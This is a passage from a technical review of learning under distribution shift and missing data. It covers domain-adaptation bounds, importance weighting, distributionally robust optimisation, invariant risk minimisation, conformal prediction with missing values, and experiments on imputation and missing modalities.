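To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the best joint classifier. On a target case, *h* can be wrong only if *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of *d*, that rate is at most ½*d* higher in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the source and target errors of *h*\* sum to λ.

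The developer can estimate *d* without any labels by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If it can hardly do so, the divergence is small. But the estimate needs an allowance for chance, which Ben-David and colleagues put at

4√((2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ))/*m*).

Here *m* is the number of unlabelled cases from each domain, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and *v* is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. With *v* = 10, *m* = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the allowance is 0.57, which is large given that an error rate cannot exceed 1. A million cases from each domain would reduce it to 0.07. Large neural networks have a VC dimension far higher than 10, so the bound is more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for calculating an error rate.

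Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) also object in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the bound requires too much similarity between the training and test data. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of cats and dogs and yellow in every later one. If the family includes classifiers that use this pixel, the divergence can reach its maximum, even though the pixel has nothing to do with cats or dogs.

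### Why the last term needs target labels

Nobody can calculate λ from unlabelled target cases, because those cases are compatible with any labelling. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this matters. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero.

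Many adaptation methods train a network to transform the inputs until both domains have the same distribution, which makes *d* small. In this example, adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs makes both uniform from 0 to 1. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source domain and to the lower half in the target domain. A classifier that is right at any point in one domain is wrong at the same point in the other, so its two errors always sum to 100%. A developer who trains on the transformed source data can reach zero source error and zero divergence with a model that is wrong on every target case. The transformation has raised λ from 0 to 1, which the developer cannot detect from the data they have.

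Aligning the domains also does harm when the outcome is more common in one of them. Suppose 40% of patients at one hospital are ill and 12% at another. If the transformed inputs have the same distribution at both, any classifier using them will label the same share of patients ill at each hospital, so its two error rates must sum to at least 28 percentage points, the difference between 40% and 12%. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound of this kind.

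Some later bounds avoid λ. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) discusses one that replaces λ with the error of one domain's true labelling rule in the other domain, but calculating this error also requires the target labels.

The practical remedy is to label some target cases. With 100 labelled night images, a developer can estimate an error rate of 15% with a standard error of about 3.6 points and no assumption about λ. The labels can also help in training. Ben-David and colleagues analyse models that minimise

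α × target error + (1 − α) × source error.

This combined error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½*d* + λ). A larger α therefore reduces the harm from unsuitable source data, but makes the model depend more on a small target sample.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, where *P*(*Y* | *X*) stays the same, a developer can correct for a changed mix of inputs by giving some training cases more weight. Let *p* be the density of inputs in training and *q* the density in deployment. The expected loss in deployment is

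∫ loss(*x*) *q*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ loss(*x*) [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] *p*(*x*) d*x*,

where loss(*x*) is the average loss over the outcomes possible at *x*. The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution in which each case has the weight *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Minimising the weighted training loss therefore targets the deployment loss.

Take 900 day images and 100 night images, and suppose that half of the images in deployment will be night images. If day images look the same as before, and night images do too, the weights are

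- day: 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56
- night: 0.5/0.1 = 5

Each group now has a total weight of 500. The cost is a noisier average, because half of it depends on only 100 images. The effective sample size measures this loss:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

If losses have the same variance in both groups, the weighted average is as uncertain as a plain average over 360 images. With 990 day images and 10 night images, the night weight would be 50 and the effective sample size about 40.

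The average squared weight, 2.78 in the main example, also appears in the theory of how well a model can learn from weighted data. Its logarithm is one form of the Rényi divergence between the two distributions. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) reports a bound on how much worse a weighted classifier can be than the best target classifier. The bound depends on this kind of divergence, the number of source cases and the complexity of the classifier.

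If there are no night images, the night weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. No weighting of the day images can replace the missing night images. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states more generally that adaptation is impossible without overlap between the domains or some additional assumption.

Developers rarely know *p* and *q*, but they can estimate their ratio. They mix equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and train a classifier to estimate the probability *c*(*x*) that an input came from deployment. The weight is then *c*/(1 − *c*). Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, apply the same idea to filling gaps. An imputation model learns from cases where the value is present but must predict it where it is absent, and under MAR this is a covariate shift. A training case whose value had probability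 η of being recorded gets the weight (1 − η)/η, so η = 0.1 gives a weight of 9. Such weights can become extreme, so the researchers cap them at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which makes the average less noisy but biased. In their simulations, weighting reduced the root mean squared error of the imputed values by an average of 3%.

### Preparing for the worst case

Importance weighting requires some knowledge of the deployment inputs. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead protects against a whole set 𝒰 of possible deployment distributions:

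minimise over *f*: max over *Q* in 𝒰 of E_*Q*[loss(*f*)].

It assumes that the real deployment distribution is in 𝒰. For example, 𝒰 might contain every reweighting that gives no training case more than five times its original weight. This includes the half-night deployment above. It does not include any kind of image missing from the training data, because five times nothing is still nothing. (Other versions let the inputs themselves move a short distance, which covers small changes such as slight blur.)

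Group DRO considers only changes in the mix of known groups, such as day and night:

minimise over *f*: max over groups *g* of E_*g*[loss(*f*)].

If deployment data is some mixture of the training groups, and cases within each group stay the same, a model's error in deployment is a weighted average of its group errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. An invented comparison of two models shows how the objectives differ.

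| Error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Day images | 5% | 10% |
| Night images | 30% | 15% |
| Training mix, 10% night | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Deployment, 50% night | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Worst group | 30% | 15% |
| Worst reweighting, up to five times | 37.5% | 52.5% |

Ordinary training selects model A, while group DRO selects model B, which is better in the half-night deployment. DRO over all reweightings, however, selects A. Its worst reweighting multiplies the weight of every misclassified image by five, so this method ranks models by average error, as ordinary training does. (With a graded loss, the rankings can differ.) Knowing the groups therefore leads to a better choice here, but someone has to define them in advance, and group DRO offers no guarantee about fog if no group contains foggy images. Group DRO can also fail when training large networks. Networks that fit every training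 image perfectly all have zero training loss in every group, so the objective is the same for all of them.

### Invariant risk minimisation and its counterexamples

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to help models predict well in environments not included in training. IRM aims to make a model rely only on relations that are the same in every training environment. Suppose the use of a portable X-ray machine is a strong sign of illness at one hospital and a weak sign at another, while a shadow on the lung is an equally strong sign at both. A model that uses only the shadow should then work at a third hospital.

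IRM looks for a representation Φ of the inputs and a single predictor *w* on top of it:

minimise over Φ and *w*: Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* must be the best predictor on Φ in every environment *e*.

*R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*. If Φ included the portable machine, each hospital would have a different best predictor, so no single *w* would meet the condition. Because the condition is hard to compute, the usual version of IRM adds a penalty that grows when a slight rescaling of the model's output would reduce the loss in some environment. IRM assumes that relations common to all the training environments will also hold in deployment, so the training environments must differ enough to expose every relation that will fail in deployment.

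Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) how easily this can fail. A small example based on their model has a label *Y* that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a stable input with mean *Y* at every hospital, and two unstable inputs, *U*₁ and *U*₂. Each input has independent normal noise of variance 1. At hospital A, *U*₁ has mean 2*Y* and *U*₂ has mean *Y*. At hospital B, these two means are swapped.

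The stable input alone predicts the label correctly 84% of the time. Each unstable input's relation to the label differs between the two hospitals, but the sum *U*₁ + *U*₂ has mean 3*Y* and variance 2 at both, so it meets the IRM condition. Using the sum along with the stable input raises training accuracy to 99%, so IRM uses it. At a new hospital where the means are −2*Y* and −*Y*, that model is right only 7% of the time.

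A third training hospital, where the two inputs both have mean 2*Y*, would expose the problem because their sum would have mean 4*Y* there. No other combination of the two inputs is stable across all three hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that linear IRM can fail in this way unless there are more training environments than unstable inputs. An image model may have thousands of unstable inputs but data from only five hospitals.

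Their result for nonlinear models is worse because it does not depend on having too few environments. They constructed a model that incurs almost no IRM penalty and matches the desired predictor on nearly all training data, yet behaves like an ordinarily trained model in environments far enough from the training ones. This is possible because the penalty applies only where there are training cases, and a flexible model can use a different rule elsewhere.

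The replies mostly add assumptions or change the method. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues combined IRM with a constraint that makes the representation discard information. They proved that this fixes important failures in linear problems where the stable inputs contain everything the data reveal about the label. The hospital example doesn't meet that condition, because the unstable inputs improve training accuracy. In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022), Wang, Si and colleagues kept Rosenfeld's model but identified the stable inputs directly from the means and variances within each class. One of their methods needs only a few environments, however many unstable inputs there are, provided the variances of those inputs change between environments.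 That method would not help in the hospital example either, because the variances are equal. Invariance can therefore work under suitable conditions, but these replies do not fix the original objective in general.

### When extrapolation is possible

Aaronson and colleagues propose a condition that does not require several training environments. They consider models that use at most *k* of *n* inputs, and assume that the true rule also uses at most *k*. With enough training cases, every such model that fits the training data perfectly also has an error of at most ε in deployment, provided that two sets of inputs keep their joint distribution: those the model uses and those the true rule uses. All other inputs can change arbitrarily. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of training cases required is

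(*v* + *k* log *n*)/ε,

where *v* is the VC dimension of the rules on *k* inputs. Going from a thousand inputs to a million only doubles log *n*.

In the example with the coloured pixel, one rule labels every picture of a cat "cat", while another labels it "cat" if the pixel is red and "dog" if it is yellow. For pictures of dogs, the labels are swapped. Both rules fit the training data equally well. A preference for rules with few inputs favours the first, but this preference is an extra assumption that cannot come from the training data.

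The distributions on the relevant inputs need not match exactly. If everything reasonably common in deployment was at least *r* times as common in training, the theorem requires roughly 1/*r* times as many cases. In the day-and-night example *r* is 0.2, so it requires about five times as many. With no night images *r* is zero, and no number of cases meets the requirement. When no rule in the family fits the labels perfectly, the error bound for matching distributions becomes the lowest achievable training error plus λ plus ε, so it again includes λ, which needs target labels. Even when a rule does fit perfectly, a developer cannot be certain which inputs the true rule uses, and can only check from unlabelled data whether the inputs used by the model have changed.

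Guarantees can also rely on the smoothness of the function being learned. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that exact values in a small region determine them throughout a connected domain. For these functions, the paper proves rates at which the error falls even when the test distribution lies well outside the training distribution. The rates depend on how smooth the function is and where the test cases lie. These results suit some problems in scientific computing, where a network approximates the solution of a physical equation. They don't apply directly to a label such as "pedestrian", which changes abruptly from no to yes.

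### Prediction intervals with a coverage guarantee

When a prediction may be poor, an honest interval around it is still useful. Split conformal prediction produces such intervals for any model. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, describe the procedure, which in its simplest form has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled calibration cases and train the model on the rest.
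2. For each calibration case, calculate a score, such as the absolute difference between the outcome and the prediction.
3. For 90% coverage, find the score at position 0.9(*n* + 1) from the smallest, rounding up.
4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus that score.

With 99 calibration cases, the score in step 3 is the 90th smallest. If these cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the new case's unknown score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so the interval contains the true outcome with at least 90% probability. If ties never occur, the probability is also at most 90% + 1/(*n* + 1), or 91% here. The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, but a bad model has large scores and therefore wide intervals.

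Exchangeability fails when the deployment distribution differs from the calibration distribution. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the nearest car, with errors uniform between 0 and 10 metres by day and between 0 and 20 metres at night. If 10% of the calibration images are night images, the method gives 90% intervals of about ±9.5 metres. If half the deployment images are night images, these intervals contain the true distance only 71% of the time.

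Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift in 2019 by using importance weights. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) explains that the extended method weights the calibration scores by the ratio of the two densities. The developer then finds the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. In the example, this widens the intervals to ±16 metres and restores 90% coverage, but only as an average of 100% by day and 80% at night.

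The new case also has a weight, and the method treats its score as infinite. If that weight is more than 10% of the total, the interval becomes infinite, which correctly indicates that the calibration data contain too little information about such cases. But this depends on accurate weights, and a classifier trained on few night images may badly underestimate how unusual a new one is.

### Intervals for incomplete cases

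Zaffran and colleagues proved that conformal prediction keeps its average coverage when developers impute missing values first. This holds under MCAR, MAR and MNAR, and for any imputation method that treats all cases alike, as long as the cases are exchangeable. But average coverage can hide large differences between missingness patterns. If intervals contain the outcome for 95% of the complete cases, which are 80% of all cases, and for 70% of the incomplete ones, the average is

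0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

An incomplete case is then six times as likely as a complete one to have an outcome outside its interval.

The worked example from the previous section, *Y* = *X*₁ + 2*X*₂ + noise, produces almost exactly these numbers. Suppose the noise is normal with variance 1 and *X*₂ is missing completely at random in 20% of cases. The best predictor's errors then have a standard deviation of 1 for complete cases and 2 for cases without *X*₂. A single interval of ±2 contains 95.4% of the outcomes in complete cases and 68.3% in incomplete ones, which averages 90.0%. To cover 90% of each group, the intervals would have to be ±1.64 for complete cases and ±3.29 for incomplete ones. Using the best possible predictor for every pattern does not solve this problem, because the correction pools all patterns.

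Zaffran and colleagues solve this problem by making the calibration cases lack the same inputs as the new case. A version called exact masking first leaves out calibration cases that lack any input the new case has. If the new case lacks *X*₂, it then deletes *X*₂ from the remaining calibration cases, imputes it, and calculates the scores from the result. This guarantees at least 90% coverage for every missingness pattern, provided that the values are MCAR and the pattern is independent of the outcome given the full inputs.

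In simulations with ten inputs, each missing 20% of the time, *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* reports 90% coverage for exact masking both on complete cases and on the pattern where the standard method did worst. However, exact masking can discard most of the calibration data. For a complete new case in this setting, only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the calibration cases are usable, about 27 out of 250. With 39 inputs, like the blood measurements mentioned earlier, the share would be below 0.02%. An alternative, nested masking, keeps every calibration case. For each one, it deletes any value that either that case or the new case lacks, and makes a temporary prediction for the new case with the same values deleted. The resulting intervals are wider than necessary.

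Coverage for each pattern also protects against changes in how common each pattern is, which are one kind of missingness shift. In the worked example, if the share of cases without *X*₂ rises from 20% to 50%, average coverage with the single interval falls from 90% to 82%. If each pattern has 90% coverage, any mixture of patterns does too, by the same reasoning as in group DRO. This holds only if the distribution of cases within each pattern stays the same, which it may not if doctors change their reasons for ordering a test.

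Removing the MCAR assumption is harder. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024) finds that guaranteeing coverage for every pattern of missing values, with no assumption about the distribution, often makes the intervals too wide to be informative. Fan, Park and colleagues impute the calibration data once, drawing the missing values at random from an estimated distribution. They then delete from the calibration cases the values that the new case lacks, and reweight those cases to correct for the remaining difference. Their guarantee covers MAR and MNAR, but the weights are density ratios that must be estimated, and errors in them can reduce coverage.

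*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) avoids imputation by using decision-tree features and missingness indicators to set each case's interval width. One version guarantees coverage among all cases that lack a given input, such as everyone without a lactate result. Another guarantees it for each pattern of missing inputs that occurs in the calibration data. For other patterns, the guarantee is only approximate, and the possible shortfall depends on how well the tree features and indicators can single out the pattern.

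## Experiments that remove part of the input

The theory describes the best possible prediction for each missingness pattern, but not how close ordinary software gets to it with a few thousand training cases. To measure this, researchers delete some inputs from complete data and compare the resulting predictions. Most of these experiments use tables of numbers, while others remove a whole modality, such as every image.

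### Better imputation, slightly better predictions

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for Prediction*, asked how much a more accurate imputation improves the final prediction. They took 19 tables with numeric inputs and a numeric outcome, and deleted each input value with a probability of either 20% or 50%. The gaps were therefore MCAR, which is the easiest case for imputation, so the researchers expected the benefit to be smaller elsewhere. They filled the gaps in four ways:

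- with the column's mean;
- with a linear prediction from the other columns, repeated column by column;
- with missForest, which does the same using random forests (averages of many decision trees);
- with the expected value under a multivariate normal distribution, as in the formula given earlier for NeuMiss.

Three models then predicted the outcome: a plain neural network, a more elaborate one called SAINT, and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. Running every combination of imputation method and model with and without missingness indicators gives 24 pipelines. SAINT and XGBoost can also take incomplete tables directly, which makes 26. The researchers learned each imputation rule from the training set alone and applied it unchanged to the test set, which several earlier benchmarks had failed to do. The experiment took about a million training runs.

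They measured both steps by R², the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the mean. For each dataset and model they had 40 pairs of an imputation R² and a prediction R², and they fitted a line through them. The slope rarely exceeded 0.1, so raising the imputation R² by 0.1 usually raised the prediction R² by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost the average slope was about 0.025 or lower. With half the values missing, the best imputation method beat the column mean by about 0.3 in imputation R², which for XGBoost is worth roughly

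0.3 × 0.025 = 0.0075

in prediction R².

The exceptions came mostly from the plain neural network without indicators. Its slope was 0.23 on a table of bicycle rentals, but adding indicators lowered it to −0.01. Flexible models gained less from good imputation than simple ones, as expected from the proof that a flexible learner can eventually work with almost any filler. When the researchers replaced the real outcomes with simulated linear ones, the correlation between imputation quality and prediction quality rose by 0.1 to 0.3. Tests that use only simulated linear outcomes will therefore tend to make an imputation method's benefits look more dependable than they are on real outcomes.

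In another run, the probability that a value was missing rose smoothly with the value itself, which is a form of MNAR. The slopes were lower throughout. For XGBoost and SAINT without indicators, they were negative on average, meaning that better imputation made predictions worse. This is probably because a model can detect gaps filled with the mean, since the same number recurs, whereas a plausible guess hides the fact that the value was missing.

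Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, found a similarly weak relationship between a method's imputation error and its classification accuracy. Across 98 datasets, the rank correlation was 0.16 in one experiment and 0.32 in the other.

### Why indicators help when gaps are random

Indicators generally improved predictions in the experiment by Le Morvan and Varoquaux, even though random gaps carry no information about the outcome. They suspect the indicators make the function easier to learn.

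The earlier example *Y* = *X*₁² + *X*₂² shows how this could work. There, the best prediction jumps by 0.75 wherever *X*₂ is missing and filled with its expected value. With the indicator *M*₂, a model can fit

*X*₁² + *X*₂² + 0.75*M*₂,

which is exactly right for complete and imputed cases alike and has no jump in *X*₁ or *X*₂. The average outcome is 2 in both groups, so the indicator on its own predicts nothing. It only tells the model which of two formulas applies.

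To test this explanation, the researchers shuffled each case's indicators among the columns, so that they still showed how many values were missing but not which ones. Shuffled indicators made predictions worse for both neural networks and left XGBoost's performance unchanged, so the benefit of real indicators did not come from the count of missing values or from a side effect of having more inputs. This fits the explanation but does not prove that jumps are the cause. Real indicators could also help by letting a model rely less on filled-in values, which would likewise require identifying those values. In a separate check, an input did matter less to the predictions when it was imputed.

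### Preparing for gaps that change

In the experiments so far, values went missing in the same way in training and in testing. The harder problem is missingness shift. Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, propose a training method for developers who don't know what the future gaps will look like. For each training case, the program does the following:

1. It predicts the label from the case as it stands, gaps included. The loss *L*₁ is −log of the probability given to the true label.
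2. It deletes each remaining value with probability *r* = 0.2 and predicts again. *L*₂ is the same loss for this more incomplete copy.
3. If the prediction in step 1 gave some label a probability of at least 95%, *L*₃ is −log of the probability that step 2 gave to that same label. Otherwise *L*₃ is zero.

Training minimises the average of *L*₁ + 15*L*₂ + 15*L*₃. Lee and colleagues derive the three terms from mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity contains about another. A prediction should keep all the information the inputs contain about the label, with or without the extra gaps, and the predictions for the two copies should share only information about the label.

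Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of 97% for the original case and 60% for the masked copy. Then *L*₁ is 0.03, and *L*₂ and *L*₃ are both 0.51. Whenever a confident prediction is right, *L*₃ just doubles the weight of *L*₂. When the model is confidently wrong, *L*₃ does harm. *L*₃ can also be used on training cases without labels, because it needs only the model's own prediction. On complete data, the average AUROC was 91.88% with all the terms, 91.35% without *L*₃ and 90.81% without *L*₂, so ordinary training on the masked copies seems to help more than *L*₃ does.

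The masking rate *r* matters because it determines which patterns the model practises on. If 15% of the values are missing to begin with, deleting a fifth of the rest leaves

1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%

missing in the copy. Training data with 0% or 30% missing give copies with 20% or 44%. Lee and colleagues tested their models at 0%, 15% and 30%, so the copies covered those conditions well. They would cover much sparser records badly. Starting from a complete record with ten inputs, fewer than one copy in a thousand lacks seven or more. In trials on three datasets, some extra masking helped and too much hurt.

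The main results are averages over ten datasets. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for some of the MAR conditions. It also includes CatBoost, another program based on decision trees.

| Missing in training | Missing in test | MIRRAMS | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 91.88 | 91.17 | 89.84 |
| 0% | 30% | 87.58 | 75.33 | 83.96 |
| 15% | 0% | 90.14 | 90.31 | 88.89 |
| 15% | 30% | 87.50 | 86.29 | 84.32 |
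| 30% | 30% | 87.08 | 86.16 | 85.62 |

Lee and colleagues write that their method consistently outperforms the others, and it does except in the third row, where XGBoost wins narrowly. Its largest lead, 12 points over XGBoost, comes from a comparison in which XGBoost was trained only on complete cases. With 15% of the training values missing, XGBoost scores 86.29 on the same test condition and the lead shrinks to about one point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including some incomplete cases in training, which a developer can do with any model by deleting values at random. The experiment did not include XGBoost trained on masked copies, which would have been the more informative comparison.

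Extra masking also prepares a model for only some kinds of change. In the hospital described at the start, a developer could hide a random fifth of the test results, but 40% of the patients whose results remained would still be ill. The model would therefore still predict a 40% risk for everybody once the hospital began to test everyone. Masking trains a model to predict from less information, but it doesn't provide data on what a result means for patients who previously went untested.

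### When special methods are worth using

Salvador and colleagues studied a different remedy, task-aware imputation. Their method starts from an ordinary imputation and trains a network to adjust each filled-in value. Training minimises the classification error plus penalties for moving far from the starting value and for poor reconstruction. A filled-in value can therefore become a worse guess at the missing value if that makes the classifier more accurate.

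The researchers tested the new method on 36 datasets where either the missing rate or the missingness mechanism changed between training and test. The table compares it with whichever of five standard imputation methods had the highest test accuracy in each case. A developer couldn't choose a method this way in practice, so the comparison is if anything unfair to the new method.

| Training → test | Mean difference in accuracy | Share of cases won |
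|---|---|---|
| 10% → 30% missing | −1.5 points | 25% |
| 10% → 50% | +12.4 | 74% |
| 10% → 70% | +8.7 | 67% |
| 30% → 10% | −1.5 | 26% |
| 30% → 50% | +14.3 | 82% |
| 30% → 70% | +10.6 | 82% |
| MCAR → MAR | −1.3 | 24% |
| MCAR → MNAR | +17.8 | 80% |
| MAR → MCAR | −2.5 | 24% |
| MAR → MNAR | +15.4 | 78% |
| MNAR → MCAR | +13.5 | 80% |
| MNAR → MAR | −2.7 | 23% |

Salvador and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on the size of the shift, but it seems to depend more on whether at least half of the test values are missing. In their results, the method loses 1.5 points when the share of missing values goes from 10% to 30% and gains 14.3 when it goes from 30% to 50%, although the two shifts are equally large. It is odd that the advantage appears so abruptly, and another group should probably repeat the experiment before anyone relies on gains of this size. None of the five rival methods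 used extra masking during training, so it's also unclear how much of the gain a developer could get from that simpler remedy.

Without any shift, task-aware imputation did only slightly better than filling in column means (or the most common category). Over the larger set of 98 datasets, it kept 89.3% of the accuracy that a classifier reached on complete data, while the simpler method kept 89.0%. A developer who compared the two on validation data with missing values like those in the training data would see little reason to choose task-aware imputation, even if the deployed model would soon receive records with half their values missing.

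Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, measured how much such a choice can worsen results. They trained three classifiers on complete sequences of measurements from 64 time-series datasets. They then removed 5% to 30% of the measurements from the validation and test sets, either at scattered points or in one continuous block, and filled the gaps by drawing a straight line between the neighbouring values. The number of measurements removed was the same in both cases, but a straight line replaces a scattered point quite well, while it can flatten an entire peak if the block is long.

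Choosing the classifier on validation data with a different kind of gap from the test data lowered its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) on the test set by an average of 1.14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.51). The loss was negligible with 5% of the values missing and reached 2.46 points at 30%. When the test data had scattered gaps, validating on data with missing blocks lowered accuracy by 1.84 points, because it steered the choice away from the classifier that was usually best. When the test data had missing blocks and the validation data had scattered gaps, the average loss was 0.44 points and not statistically significant.

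These losses are modest, partly because there were only three classifiers to choose from and a different choice was often just as good. The wrong validation pattern changed which classifier was selected in 35.5% of comparisons. Still, the remedy of Zhao and colleagues takes almost no effort. A developer who expects a sensor to fail for minutes at a time can delete blocks of that length from the validation data before choosing a model.

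### Imputers trained in advance

Someone who knows why values will be missing might also train an imputer for that kind of missingness. Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, do this with a tabular foundation model, a network trained on many tables so that it can handle a new one without further training. They trained their model, TabImpute, on about 1.2 million synthetic tables. It predicts each missing cell from the rest of that cell's row and column. To train a version for another pattern of missing values, they change only the program that deletes values from the synthetic tables. Training each version takes about 10 to 15 hours on a single powerful graphics processor.

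They tested the models on MissBench, their benchmark of 42 small tables and 11 missingness patterns: MCAR, one kind of MAR and nine kinds of MNAR. The score is the root mean squared error divided by the column's standard deviation, so filling every gap with the column's mean would score about 1 under MCAR. The default TabImpute model, trained only on MCAR gaps, averaged 0.819 under MCAR. missForest, a well-known method, averaged 1.018, no better than filling in the mean on these small tables. Over all 11 patterns, TabImpute averaged 1.585 and missForest 1.966, and TabImpute had the lower error in 326 of 462 comparisons.

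A model trained on purely random gaps also copes with many other patterns. Feitelberg and colleagues explain that random deletion eventually produces nearly every arrangement of gaps, though some more often than others, and that the model learns only how missing values relate to recorded ones. They also tried to train one model on several mechanisms, but failed. The model forgot earlier patterns when it learned them one after another, and when trained on a mix of three, it concentrated on one and did worse overall.

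Specialists could help when the guess about the mechanism was right. For values that go missing because of their own size, the matching specialist reduced the error from 2.184 to 1.716, but it scored 1.135 on MCAR gaps, worse than filling with the mean. Every model did badly on sensors that cannot record values beyond some limit, and the specialist for that pattern (3.758) did worse than the one trained on values missing because of their own size (3.018). Since nobody can tell MAR from MNAR by looking at the data, choosing a specialist means relying on outside knowledge that may be wrong.

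All of these scores measure how accurately the models fill gaps, not how well an outcome can be predicted afterwards. Salvador and colleagues included TabImpute among their five standard methods, and with it the classifier kept 87.9% of its complete-data accuracy, slightly less than with column means. When the missing rate changed between training and test, TabImpute came last of all six methods, so the best imputer on one benchmark can be among the worst on another that measures the accuracy of the final prediction.

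Importance-weighted imputation, described in the previous section, shows the same division. In the simulations by Shannon and colleagues, weighting reduced the error of the imputed values in 20 of 24 combinations of dataset and imputation model. It improved their overall distribution more, reducing the Wasserstein distance (how far the imputed values would have to move to match the distribution of the true ones) by 7% on average. Error fell less for random forests and neural networks than for linear imputation. That makes sense, because a model flexible enough to learn the right relation everywhere doesn't need weights to focus its fit on part of the data. In the classification test, XGBoost performed about equally well with weighted imputation, unweighted imputation and no imputation, while a linear classifier clearly improved.

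In *Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) skipped imputation and trained a foundation model to predict labels directly from incomplete tables. Its synthetic training tables include rules by which one gap causes another, as when a person who skips "do you smoke?" never reaches "how many cigarettes a day?" During training, the model in effect averages over possible values of the missing inputs, which is also the goal of marginalisation, but it needs no separate calculation for each case. The researchers claim the best results on 43 classification benchmarks, and prove that the predictions are close to optimal if real tables resemble the synthetic ones. A developer would therefore need to know how closely a given hospital's records resemble the synthetic tables.

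### Removing all the images

When a whole modality disappears, a model can do worse than one that never used it. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, compared three arrangements on classification tasks with text and images:

- a model trained and tested on both;
- a model trained and tested on text alone;
- a model trained on both and then tested on text alone.

They did this for 27 combinations of model design and dataset, and in 26 of them the arrangements ranked in that order from best to worst. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Withholding the images from a model trained on both lowered F1 by 4.74 points on average, but the drop ranged from 0.08 to 20.29.

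The example *Y* = *X*₁ + 2*X*₂ + noise from the theory section already shows the result that Sui and colleagues call counterintuitive. Here *X*₁ stands for the text and *X*₂ for the image. Excluding noise, the mean squared error was 4 for the full model without *X*₂ and 3 for the rule that a model trained on *X*₁ alone would learn.

The average loss of 4.74 points therefore combines error from missing information with error from using the wrong function. In the example, 3 of the 4 units of error come from losing information that only *X*₂ contained, and no training method can remove them. The remaining unit comes from using the wrong function. For a real system, the recoverable part is the gap between the model trained on text alone and the full model without images. This gap is smaller than the total loss in all 26 of those combinations. The largest loss came from a dataset on which the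 model has to judge whether a picture supports a written statement, which is hardly possible without the picture.

### Training methods for missing modalities

**Modality dropout** extends the idea of extra masking to whole modalities. For each training case, the program randomly keeps the image or replaces it with a blank, and the model must predict the label either way. The method is easy to add to most designs, but a single model has to compromise between several patterns of missing inputs. In the same example, if training drops *X*₂ from half of the cases and fills in zero, the best coefficients for a linear model are about 1.57 for *X*₁ and 1.71 for *X*₂.

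| Model | Error with both inputs | Error with *X*₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 0 | 4 |
| Trained on *X*₁ only | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on both, with *X*₂ dropped half the time | 0.24 | 3.18 |

When *X*₂ is missing, dropout removes most of the avoidable error, but it adds a little error when both inputs are present. A flexible network could in principle reach 0 and 3 if missing images are recognisably marked, since it can then use a different function for each pattern of missing inputs. The dropout rate matters for the same reason as the masking rate in MIRRAMS. If images will be missing from 1% of cases, dropping them half the time devotes much of the training to a rare problem.

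**Shared-and-specific representations** separate information the modalities share from information found in only one of them. One part of the network turns text and images into a shared code, and a training penalty pushes the shared codes for the text and image of the same case towards each other. Other parts produce a separate code for each modality. If the image is missing, the text still supplies the shared code, while the image-specific code is left blank or set to an average value. In the example, *X*₂ equals 0.5*X*₁ plus an independent remainder with variance 0.75. The shared part accounts for a quarter of the variance of *X*₂, so any method that reconstructs *X*₂ from *X*₁, even one with a perfect shared code, would leave at least three quarters of that variance unexplained.

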